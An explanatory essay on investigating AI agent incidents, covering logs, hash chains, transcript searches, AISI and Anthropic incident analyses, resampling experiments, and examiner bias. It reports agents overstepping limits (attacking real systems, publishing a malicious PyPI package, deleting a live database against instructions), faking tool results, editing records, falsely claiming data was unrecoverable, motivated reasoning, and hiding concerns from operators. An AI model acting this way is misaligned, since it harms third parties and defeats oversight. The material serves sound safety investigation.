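OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier and stores it with the result, so an investigator can match a command to its outcome. The logs also contain the identifier. If a tool call appears in the logs but not in the transcript, someone or something may have edited the transcript.

A call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript is not proof, because a crash at the wrong moment might also cause this mismatch. An investigator could estimate how often that happens by crashing a test copy repeatedly. The logs disappear quickly, so a call that appears only in the transcript usually means little, and the check works only if somebody copies the logs within about a day.

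The transcript can also mislead someone who is trying to assign blame. When the main agent delegates a task, the subagent's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the "user", and the link back to the main agent is in a different file. An examiner who reads only the subagent's transcript could conclude that a person gave the order. With some models, the transcript contains reasoning and tool results that OpenClaw never showed the user, so a warning in the transcript doesn't prove that the user saw it.

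Investigators need similar care when a trace is missing. When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of recurring duties instead. So an investigator who finds no scheduled task can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder.

The best check on an agent's own records is a record that someone else kept. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the July attack from more than 17,000 events in its systems. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents that caused those events. Matching the two sets of records requires a common clock. METR reports its times in UTC and warns that it had to reconstruct some of them, so they may be slightly off. Such small errors hardly matter over a week, but they could matter if two agents ran similar commands seconds apart.

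### Recorded and reconstructable actions

A log can mention every action and still omit details needed to establish what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures action coverage and record fidelity separately. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of necessary details that the record preserves for each recorded action.

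Suppose an agent makes 100 database queries, and the log records the time and database name for each but not the query text or the data returned. If an investigator needs all four details, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 50%. The investigator can prove from the log that the agent used the database, but can't tell whether it read one customer's address or every customer's.

The missing details also limit which rules anyone can enforce. For example, a company might forbid its agent to open the records of customers who have closed their accounts. If the log doesn't record whether an account is closed, nobody can tell from it whether the agent complied. Nian and colleagues prove that the same is true of any rule that depends on a detail the log never records, however many events the log contains. A company that reports "no violations found" should therefore say whether its records could have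 revealed one.

A log can lack context even when it records each action in full. In another of their examples, an agent queries customer records and sends an email that discloses too much. The log includes both actions but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent rewrote it and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. An investigator who saw only this log might blame the agent alone for a message that a person had approved.

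### Tamper-evident logs

Someone with an interest in the outcome often controls the log. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, present a logging system that lets an outsider detect later changes. It combines several standard techniques:

1. The recorder writes each action in a fixed format. The entry includes the command the model proposed, any safety check, any human approval, the command that actually ran and its result.
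2. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. To hide the change, they must rewrite entry 41, then entry 42, and so on to the end.
3. After every hundred entries, for example, the recorder combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash remains. It then mixes in the final hash of the previous batch, so that a missing batch leaves a visible gap.
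4. The recorder publishes the final hash somewhere the log's owner can't change it, such as a public blockchain.

To check one entry in a batch of a hundred, a person needs the entry and about seven other hashes. From these they recompute the final hash and compare it with the published one. They don't have to see the other 99 entries, which may be confidential.

Publishing the hashes is essential in a dispute with the log's owner, because a company that keeps the whole chain to itself can alter entry 40, recompute everything after it and present a chain with no visible fault. Publication doesn't need a blockchain if both sides agree beforehand on a timestamping service they trust. Neither delay nor cost is much of an obstacle. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a typical delay of 48 millionths of a second per action and a cost of $2.30 to publish the hashes for 100,000 actions. In their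 tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering without a false alarm.

The system can't show that the log is complete, because it protects only the events that reach the recorder. An agent that runs commands outside the monitored tools leaves an intact chain with no record of those commands. An intruder who takes over the computer can write false entries from then on and rewrite anything recorded since the last published hash. Publishing hashes more often shortens the period open to rewriting but doesn't eliminate it.

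A hash chain can show that an entry hasn't been changed since it was recorded, but not that the entry was true. If Horizon had used one, it would have preserved the Post Office's false shortfalls. Agents can also create false entries, which a hash chain would preserve in the same way. In the OpenAI incident, agents learned to make a tool call appear to run one command while it ran another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports false tool results in more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those the investigators had. All the cases the investigators saw were small tests that were easy to notice, such as a command with a built-in pause that returned a result instantly.

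### A worked case at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in late July in which agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI had set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Ten of the 122 runs included unauthorized actions on the live internet, and AISI recorded 19 such actions.

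In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. The model invented people to vouch for the code and pressed a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's technical paper includes a timeline of this run covering 34.5 hours, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

On July 28, up to three days after the behavior began, security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The transcripts already contained the attack, but AISI was not monitoring them during the test. Its general network monitoring covered all the machines, regardless of the agents' assigned tasks. OpenAI's alert on July 19 also came from outside the transcripts. Its security system flagged unusual use of credentials, eight days after the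 agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Network records have limits too. Tor encrypts its traffic, so the alert showed that data was leaving but not what it was or why. The alert also led AISI to only one run, and AISI found the others by scanning all the transcripts with software and having experts read them. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends that testers preserve both network records and transcripts during every run, which seems right, since each filled a gap in the other.

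One agent left public instructions for reusing its GitHub accounts, and later agents followed them. An account name therefore doesn't identify a run, and an investigator has to match each GitHub action to a command in a particular transcript. When someone challenged the malicious code, the agent also edited its earlier GitHub activity to look harmless, which made the transcript more reliable than the GitHub record in this case. AISI and GitHub have since removed what the agents left behind, so outsiders probably can't compare it with the transcripts themselves.

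### Why 19 actions are not a rate

The report's figures imply this breakdown, given that the two actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, but this is not a probability, because one run can contain many actions and most of the 19 belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. The total also depends on how the cataloguer divides up events. Willison's extract shows the agent emailing two maintainers and making five file transfers, which one person might count as a single phishing campaign and another as seven actions.

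Counting runs is better. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. But the formula assumes the runs were independent. Later agents found and used what earlier ones had left, so one agent's behavior may have made the same behavior more likely in other runs, and the interval is therefore too narrow. The runs also differed, because a faulty prompt in some led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution.

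Even an exact figure would apply only to this challenge, with open internet access and no filters. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is elsewhere. It later built a separate large-scale evaluation to measure how common the behavior is, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

Collecting more incident reports would not solve the problem. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that a report written after a successful attack leaves out the attempts that failed or that a safeguard blocked. Without the total number of attempts, we can't calculate a rate. Only one incident in the paper's collection happened in ordinary deployment, which might mean that such incidents are rare there or that testers look harder for them than customers do.

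### Searching transcripts is a test

When a company searches its transcripts and reports finding nothing more, it may have missed cases, because such searches have a false-negative rate. Anthropic (2026) gives unusually full figures for two searches it ran for cases of its Claude models breaking into real systems during hacking exercises.

The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had left out, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The search apparently missed this incident because it never covered those transcripts, not because it misjudged them. Testing how well the software recognizes an attack would not have exposed this error. A reviewer would also have needed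 to check how Anthropic chose which transcripts to include.

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search found four out of four incidents, but that is a very small test. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, it shows with 95% confidence only that the hit rate is above about 47%, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. If the true rate were 47%, the search would miss one further incident 53% of the time and both of two further incidents 28% of the time.

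The real hit rate may well be much higher than 47%, but four out of four may overstate it. Anthropic knew what the four incidents looked like when it ran the search. All four came from exercises by the same outside partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble an incident nobody has found. Any transcript with no recognizable web or network address would also have been excluded before Claude saw it. Hiding invented incidents among the real transcripts would measure the hit rate much better.

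False alarms also matter when the target is this rare. The four incidents consisted of seven runs. If Claude wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have to sort through about 920 false alarms to find those seven. Reviewing the transcripts without AI isn't realistic either, because a person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years.

AI reviewers can also make mistakes that a larger search won't fix. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's account persuaded it that the targets were simulated. METR relied heavily on what it called "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyze transcripts. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quote one case in which an analysis agent failed to say clearly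 that another agent's behavior was malicious. METR called the resulting write-up "substantially misleading". A reviewer that sees only network addresses and commands would be harder to persuade, but it would also miss innocent explanations.

### Logging duties in the EU

European law will eventually require some companies to keep the records that these investigations depend on. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the relevant articles of the EU's AI Act, all of which concern systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 18 covers technical documentation, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, for at least six months in most cases. Under Article 26, companies that use the systems must keep the logs they control for a similar period and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.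 Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents and to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the logging duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Until the duties apply, an investigator can't assume that even a high-risk system has kept logs.

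Many agents will fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but does not name investment advice, so the assistant in the financial example might not count as high-risk. A personal assistant like OpenClaw usually wouldn't either. The Act also exempts most research and testing before a product goes on the market, which is when the July 2026 incidents happened.

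## Establishing why an agent did it

Surviving records may prove that an agent broke into a company's server without showing why. "Why" can refer to a cause, which is something whose absence would have made the break-in less likely, such as an instruction that an outsider planted in a web page. It can also refer to what the agent believed, for example that the server was part of an exercise. People who assign blame usually want to know both, and both are harder to establish than the break-in.

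An agent may have done something partly by chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent in the same situation can act differently on different occasions. In one incident from 2026, an internal research model at Anthropic attacked an outside company during a hacking exercise and stopped after recognizing the company's name. Anthropic then re-ran the model from that moment many times, for up to ten actions each, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns, though the original transcript alone might suggest that the model backs off when it learns that a target is real. If every stretch of ten actions offers a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would still stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945^20). But if most reruns have settled into an attack that nothing will interrupt, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the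 truth, and a single transcript cannot show which.

The other reason is that the agent's own account comes from the system under investigation. The model produces both its written reasoning and its answers to questions, and the training that shaped them also shaped the conduct in dispute. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models on hacking tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked.

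### Anthropic's reversal

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was that Claude regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

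In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers now described two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

The three incidents also differed. Claude Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real website. It attacked anyway, assuming that a company its workstation could reach, with almost the same name as the fictional one, must be part of the exercise. The July explanation fitted this incident badly, even if one takes all of the model's written reasoning at face value.

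The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to hack a fictional company, and it read that a simulated user there would regularly try to install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, so Mythos 5 set up an account and published a malicious one. Fifteen outside systems installed it, all probably belonging to security firms that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the firm's live database. In its reasoning, the model called all this a simulation almost to the end. Anthropic examined the transcript in four ways, none of which is enough by itself to establish why the model did it.

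### What the model wrote at the time

Investigators usually begin with the written reasoning because it is already in the transcript. In the cases Anthropic examined, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly labeled new evidence as a sign of the real internet only three times (1.1%). It described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in 27%. When PyPI's registration page turned out to have bot protection, the model wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

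Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence by showing separate copies of the model individual tool outputs from the incident and asking whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the outputs as real. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but something about the situation kept it from doing so during the incident.

The comparison is not quite like for like, because the copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore. Excluding the 27% of cases where the original ignored it raises the 1.1% only to about 1.5%, so this explains little of the gap. A better defense of the model is that it was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, which is a good reason to expect a simulation. But that reason should weaken as outputs that are more probable on the real internet accumulate, and Mythos 5 took more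 than 1,800 actions. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each new output was twice as probable on the real internet. If the outputs were independent, ten of them would shift the odds by a factor of 1,024, to about 10 to 1 in favor of the real internet.

The internal research model did somewhat better. It spent a long stretch testing whether the internet was real, and it labeled 31% of the evidence from that stretch as real. Copies of the model that saw the same items one at a time labeled 66% as real. The model still decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and in reruns of the same stretch it reached that conclusion 75% of the time.

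Written reasoning doesn't always include everything that affects a model's actions, so a consideration missing from the transcript may still have played a part.

### Questioning copies of the agent

An investigator can cut off an agent's transcript at any point, insert a question, and record the answer, then ask a fresh copy with no memory of the first question the same thing in different words. Investigators can't interview a human witness this way. But the agent's answers vary with the wording of the question and where in the transcript it appears.

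When Anthropic stopped Mythos 5 shortly after it had committed to the PyPI plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, up to about 88% of the answers acknowledged that they might. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. It rose to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces a long transcript with the model's own summary so that the work can continue. The evidence that the internet was real had not weakened and then recovered over this period.

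Mythos 5 also answered differently depending on who it was told would read the answer. It admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people, but cautions that the effect isn't large. The promise of privacy might also have hinted that there was something to admit. Asking a model the private question inside a genuine simulation would show how much the hint contributes. In any case, the 27% figure is no better evidence than the 13% figure of what the model "really" thought.

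Follow-up questions exposed contradictions in Mythos 5's answers. When the model conceded some chance of real harm, often with a hedge such as 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%.

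Leading questions influence models' answers, as they do people's. When asked whether it was authorized to access the real company's system, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, and the model conceded every time that it did not. Someone could quote the first answer to show an honest mistake or the second to show guilt. Investigators should therefore report every question in full, the number of copies of the model asked, and the distribution of replies.

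### Changing the evidence and running it again

Resampling means re-running a model from a chosen point in a transcript, often with something changed, to see what it does. It tests the cause directly and doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, then making the internet look real should have made the attack less common.

Anthropic added signs that the target was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates, to the tool output that the model saw just before it settled on the PyPI plan. The share of reruns in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, the model noted that this looked like the real index, or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

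Here are the results for all three models, with the share of reruns in which the model went ahead:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Went ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live and not a replica | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a long-established business | 67% |
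| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | 100% |
| Research model | A neutral sentence inserted into its reasoning | 86% |
| Research model | A sentence in its reasoning stating that the target was real | 0% |

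In the rows for Opus 4.7, evidence that the company was real made no difference, which makes sense because the model had already written that it was real. Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, so a mistaken assumption about authorization was probably part of the cause. The model also hardly ever checked; it raised ownership or authorization as a question in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns.

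Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Under the July account, the attack rate should fall as the model comes to describe its target as possibly real, but the rate did not fall. An outright statement that the target was real did stop the model from uploading the package as planned, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Both results fit a model that goes ahead unless it is certain of doing harm. One could still say that it "thought" the target was simulated, but that thought would explain little of why it attacked.

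The control in this experiment is a neutral sentence. Inserting even that into the research model's reasoning raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%, so an investigator who compared an edited transcript only with the untouched one would wrongly attribute some of the increase to the content of the edit.

The position of an edit in the transcript also affects the result. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. An operator's warning early in a long transcript is therefore weak evidence that the warning was still influencing the agent hours later.

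Some of the zeros in the table are less certain than they look. The percentages for Opus 4.7 are consistent with 48 reruns per version, and by the rule of three, a result of none in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. A more serious problem is that each rerun starts from a transcript in which the model has already done questionable things, and in the longer reruns another Claude model makes up the tool outputs, so some of the misconduct may be the model continuing a story rather than repeating a decision. Anthropic accordingly says it most trusts the written reasoning and the follow-up answers, which researchers have the most experience interpreting. That may be reasonable for establishing what the model believed, but resampling seems to be better evidence of what caused its behavior, because the written reasoning misled Anthropic in July.

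### Reading the activations

A model's activations are the numbers that pass through it as it processes text. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph describing it. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a given word.

Both tools found faint signs of doubt behind Mythos 5's confident wording. Where its reasoning described the environment as simulated, the lens picked up words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text, a ratio of 1.4 that is too small to be conclusive. The autoencoder's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the reasoning called it simulated. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the 19% without the false-positive rate, which is how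 often the same signal appears when a model correctly calls its environment simulated.

The autoencoder can also produce false descriptions, and its true ones can be ambiguous. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%), it described the model as rationalizing, for example as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing out an argument that it was in a simulation, so the description might only summarize the text. Anthropic calls the activation results inconclusive on their own.

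These methods leave three possible explanations for the PyPI attack. The first is that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake about where it was, but the 79% figure and the failure of realistic evidence to change its conduct both count heavily against this. The second is that its drive to finish the task biased how it read the evidence, which fits most of the results. The third is that it knew the internet was real and pretended otherwise. This explanation rests on the activations and the private note, which are the weakest evidence, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. An investigator could defend the second explanation in a report, but not the third.

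Few investigators could read the activations for themselves, because that requires the model's weights, which Anthropic keeps.

### The October replays of the British incident

AISI was more careful than Anthropic about why its own July incident happened, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project on GitHub. AISI said in August that it was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

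*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published in October, describes how its researchers tried to find out:

1. They took the compaction summary that the model would work from just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They removed loaded words. The model's own summary had called real people "personas", which turned a guess into a premise for everything that followed.
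3. They added between 0 and 16 clarifications indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.
4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the internet, and ran this 25 times for each number of clarifications.
5. Separately, they asked copies of the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope.

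With about four clarifications, Mythos 5's output stated more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, the model continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. After the researchers added a section to the summary headed with an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

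This result and Anthropic's can both be right, though this one looks worse. In Anthropic's test, a single blunt line in a tool output stopped the PyPI upload completely. Anthropic put that line immediately before the model's next move, where its own reminder experiment suggests text has the most influence. AISI put its clarifications in a summary that fell further back in the context over 50 turns. AISI also counted preparations for an attack, while Anthropic's zero covers only one route. It would be wrong to quote either figure as the rate at which Mythos 5 ignores clear evidence.

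AISI went further than Anthropic in analyzing the quality of the model's arguments. It listed 15 justifications it considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared when the model was asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, so the maintainer must be an AI agent planted for the exercise. Human programmers who use Claude as an assistant keep such files too, so the file has a likelihood ratio of about 1. In 12% of answers, the model cited the date, 2026, as a sign of simulation, although the year really was 2026.

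All the invalid arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which AISI sees as a sign of "motivated reasoning". This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real and a true conclusion can be supported without invalid arguments. It is more persuasive that Mythos 5 produced more invalid justifications than weaker Claude models did, so a lack of ability can't explain them.

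Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their conduct, but its size depended on the question. Six of seven models often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, AISI saw a clear gap in three models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's report, and the two groups had shared findings, so the reports are not entirely independent confirmations.

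Replays may become less useful as models improve, because a model that recognizes a replay may behave differently in it. In 89% of AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so AISI left it out of the main incident analysis. Newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, which delivered malicious code in 60% of the exercises, but they also suspected far more often that someone was testing their conduct. AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behavior and how much from better detection of tests.

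### Software that looks for the decisive mistake

Most companies whose agents fail will never commission investigations like these, and several research groups are trying to automate a simpler part of the job. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this part as finding the mistake step, the earliest step in a failed run whose error caused the failure. Researchers score the software on step accuracy, the share of runs in which it names that step, and on agent accuracy, the share in which it names a step by the right agent, even if it is the wrong step.

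The usual test is Who&When, which *DeFA* (2026) describes as a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, in which people have marked the step where the mistake occurred. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and their best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. In *ReCast* (2026), three more recent language models went through transcripts from Who&When and a second benchmark step by step, and still picked the right step only 11% to 32% of the time. *StepFinder* (2026) reports that a specialized program significantly outperforms language models on Who&When, at lower cost.

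An investigator who relied on a method with 32% step accuracy would blame the wrong step about two times in three. High agent accuracy would not solve this, because the same agent can act at several steps. If a planning agent spoke at steps 2, 9 and 15 and made the fatal error at step 2, software that names step 15 would be scored as correct on the agent despite identifying the wrong act.

Even the better scores may not carry over to a real dispute. StepFinder gives extra attention to early steps, which helps if the benchmark's failures tend to begin early but could mislead if the disputed failure began late. Benchmarks can also supply the correct answer to the task the agents failed, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that real investigators often don't have it. *BLADE* (2026) also withholds the answer and removes data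 that would reveal where the benchmark's makers inserted an error.

The marked step is a judgment. Some runs in a newer version of the benchmark have several acceptable answers, and *DeFA* also scores methods on whether they come within one or three steps of the marked one. An investigator could check a proposed step by resampling, which means correcting the step and seeing whether the reruns succeed. At present the software is better suited to suggesting where a person should look first.

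### Causes outside the agent and the Replit deletion

Sometimes the most useful explanation of why an agent did something concerns the people who set it up. In a fourth incident that Anthropic found later, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. The command for giving up failed because of another configuration error. The model tried seven more times, then broke into a third party's machine. The research model had no way to give up either. When Anthropic re-ran it with a working command and a promise of no penalty, it quit in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Whatever the model believed, the lack of a way to give up was a cause of the attack in the sense that supplying one prevented it.

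The same issue arose over permissions in a commercial dispute involving Replit, a company whose AI agent builds software for customers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, told the agent to make no further changes. It then deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. In explanations that Lemkin published, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results and that the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when Lemkin tried it.

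The claim about the restore was false, and Lemkin could check it in minutes, but the claim about panic can't be checked that way. It may just be the sort of apology that usually follows an accusation, which a model trained on human writing can produce whether or not it describes anything that happened inside the model. To test the claim about the empty results, someone could have re-run the agent many times from just before the deletion, with and without those results.

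Lemkin's complaint did not depend on why the agent deleted the data. His instruction not to change anything was text the agent might disregard, whereas other software enforces database permissions. The agent had permission to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and the company began automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones. A technical examiner could have established from the settings alone that only the agent's compliance protected the data. Whether Replit or Lemkin should have noticed this beforehand depends on what the company had told customers about the agent's access.

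## Blind tests and protection against examiner bias

Each kind of evidence described so far needs an examiner to interpret it, and that examiner usually knows who is accused. Knowing this can change what even experienced examiners see.

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The FBI compared a fingerprint from the Spanish investigation with millions of prints in its database and declared a match with Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim American lawyer. Several other examiners confirmed the match, and the FBI arrested him. He went free two weeks later, after Spanish police announced they had found the print's real owner, as *Fingerprints, Experts and Emotions* recounts.

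A search through millions of prints is likely to turn up an innocent person whose print closely resembles the right one. The US Justice Department's inspector general also blamed circular reasoning, in which examiners who have studied the suspect's clean print start to see its details in the blurred one. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory changed its procedure partly in response.

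### How context changes expert judgment

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the Mayfield error to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. All five had agreed to be tested without warning during the next 12 months. For each expert, the researchers found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match in a real case in 2000. A colleague then presented the pair as the one the FBI had got wrong and asked for an opinion based on the prints alone. One expert called it a match again, three said it was definitely not a match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

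The experiment tested only five experts, and the story gave them a very strong hint. It also had no control group re-examining old prints without the story, so some of the experts might have changed their minds anyway. But two other experts who knew nothing about the cases had confirmed all five matches, so the three who reversed themselves were probably wrong the second time.

Later studies used hints that examiners might meet in ordinary work. Dror and Charlton told six fingerprint examiners that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiners changed 4 of 24 earlier judgments (17%), according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025). Dror and Greg Hampikian examined a rape case in which the original DNA analysts, who knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain, concluded that another man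 could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. When 17 analysts from a different laboratory saw the same data without the background information, 12 excluded him, 4 called the evidence inconclusive, and 1 agreed with the original finding. The 17 also disagreed with one another, so context may not explain all of the difference. The DNA came from several people, and bias can affect judgments most when evidence is hard to interpret.

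*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In the study closest to reading an agent's logs, Nina Sunde and Dror gave digital forensic examiners the same evidence with different background information. According to Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias*, how much the examiners found depended on the background information, and they often disagreed with one another.

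Stewart and Kukucka's experiment resembles the situation of a teacher who reads an essay alongside a detector score. They showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and three possible matches, each with a randomly assigned "confidence score". On a seven-point scale of similarity to the robber, people rated the face with a score of 98 higher (4.2) than the face with a score of 84 (3.2). However, the scores had no effect on which face people picked as the robber's. In a parallel task, an irrelevant criminal record did affect the choice. A teacher who has seen a score of 98% may likewise find the prose more mechanical, even if the teacher would have made the same accusation without seeing the score.

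Some forensic scientists object that background information is often true and makes conclusions more accurate, but it can also lower the examiner's threshold for declaring a match. Suppose an examiner working without context declares a match for 80% of same-source pairs and 1% of different-source pairs, so that a match has a likelihood ratio of 80. After reading a disturbing case file, the examiner declares matches more readily, and the rates rise to 90% and 5%. The ratio falls to 18, but a jury that hears the published error rates will still treat it as 80. The jury may also hear about the confession that influenced the examiner, and so count the confession twice. Albright and colleagues describe a model by Bill Thompson in which thresholds lowered by irrelevant information markedly increased the risk of convicting an innocent person.

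### Revealing information in a fixed order

The standard remedy is linear sequential unmasking, which gives examiners case information in a planned order. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that examiners should see only information relevant to the task, beginning with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting. The expert records an opinion at each stage and any later change to it. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* also describes evidence line-ups, in which the examiner must pick the right reference sample from a set that includes known wrong ones.

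Someone other than the analyst must withhold information that could bias the analysis. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which does most of its work for the city's police, uses case managers as intermediaries between investigators and analysts. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, its toxicologists could once read the whole police file but now receive bar-coded blood tubes and the type of offense. DNA analysts still need more information, because a victim's account may show which part of a shirt to test.

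For a disputed essay, the procedure could go like this:

1. An administrator removes the student's name, the detector score and the teacher's comments.
2. A reviewer from outside the course reads the essay among five others from the same assignment, and writes down which of them, if any, look machine-written and why.
3. The reviewer sees the drafts and edit history, and records a new opinion.
4. The reviewer sees the score and the teacher's reasons last, and explains any further change.

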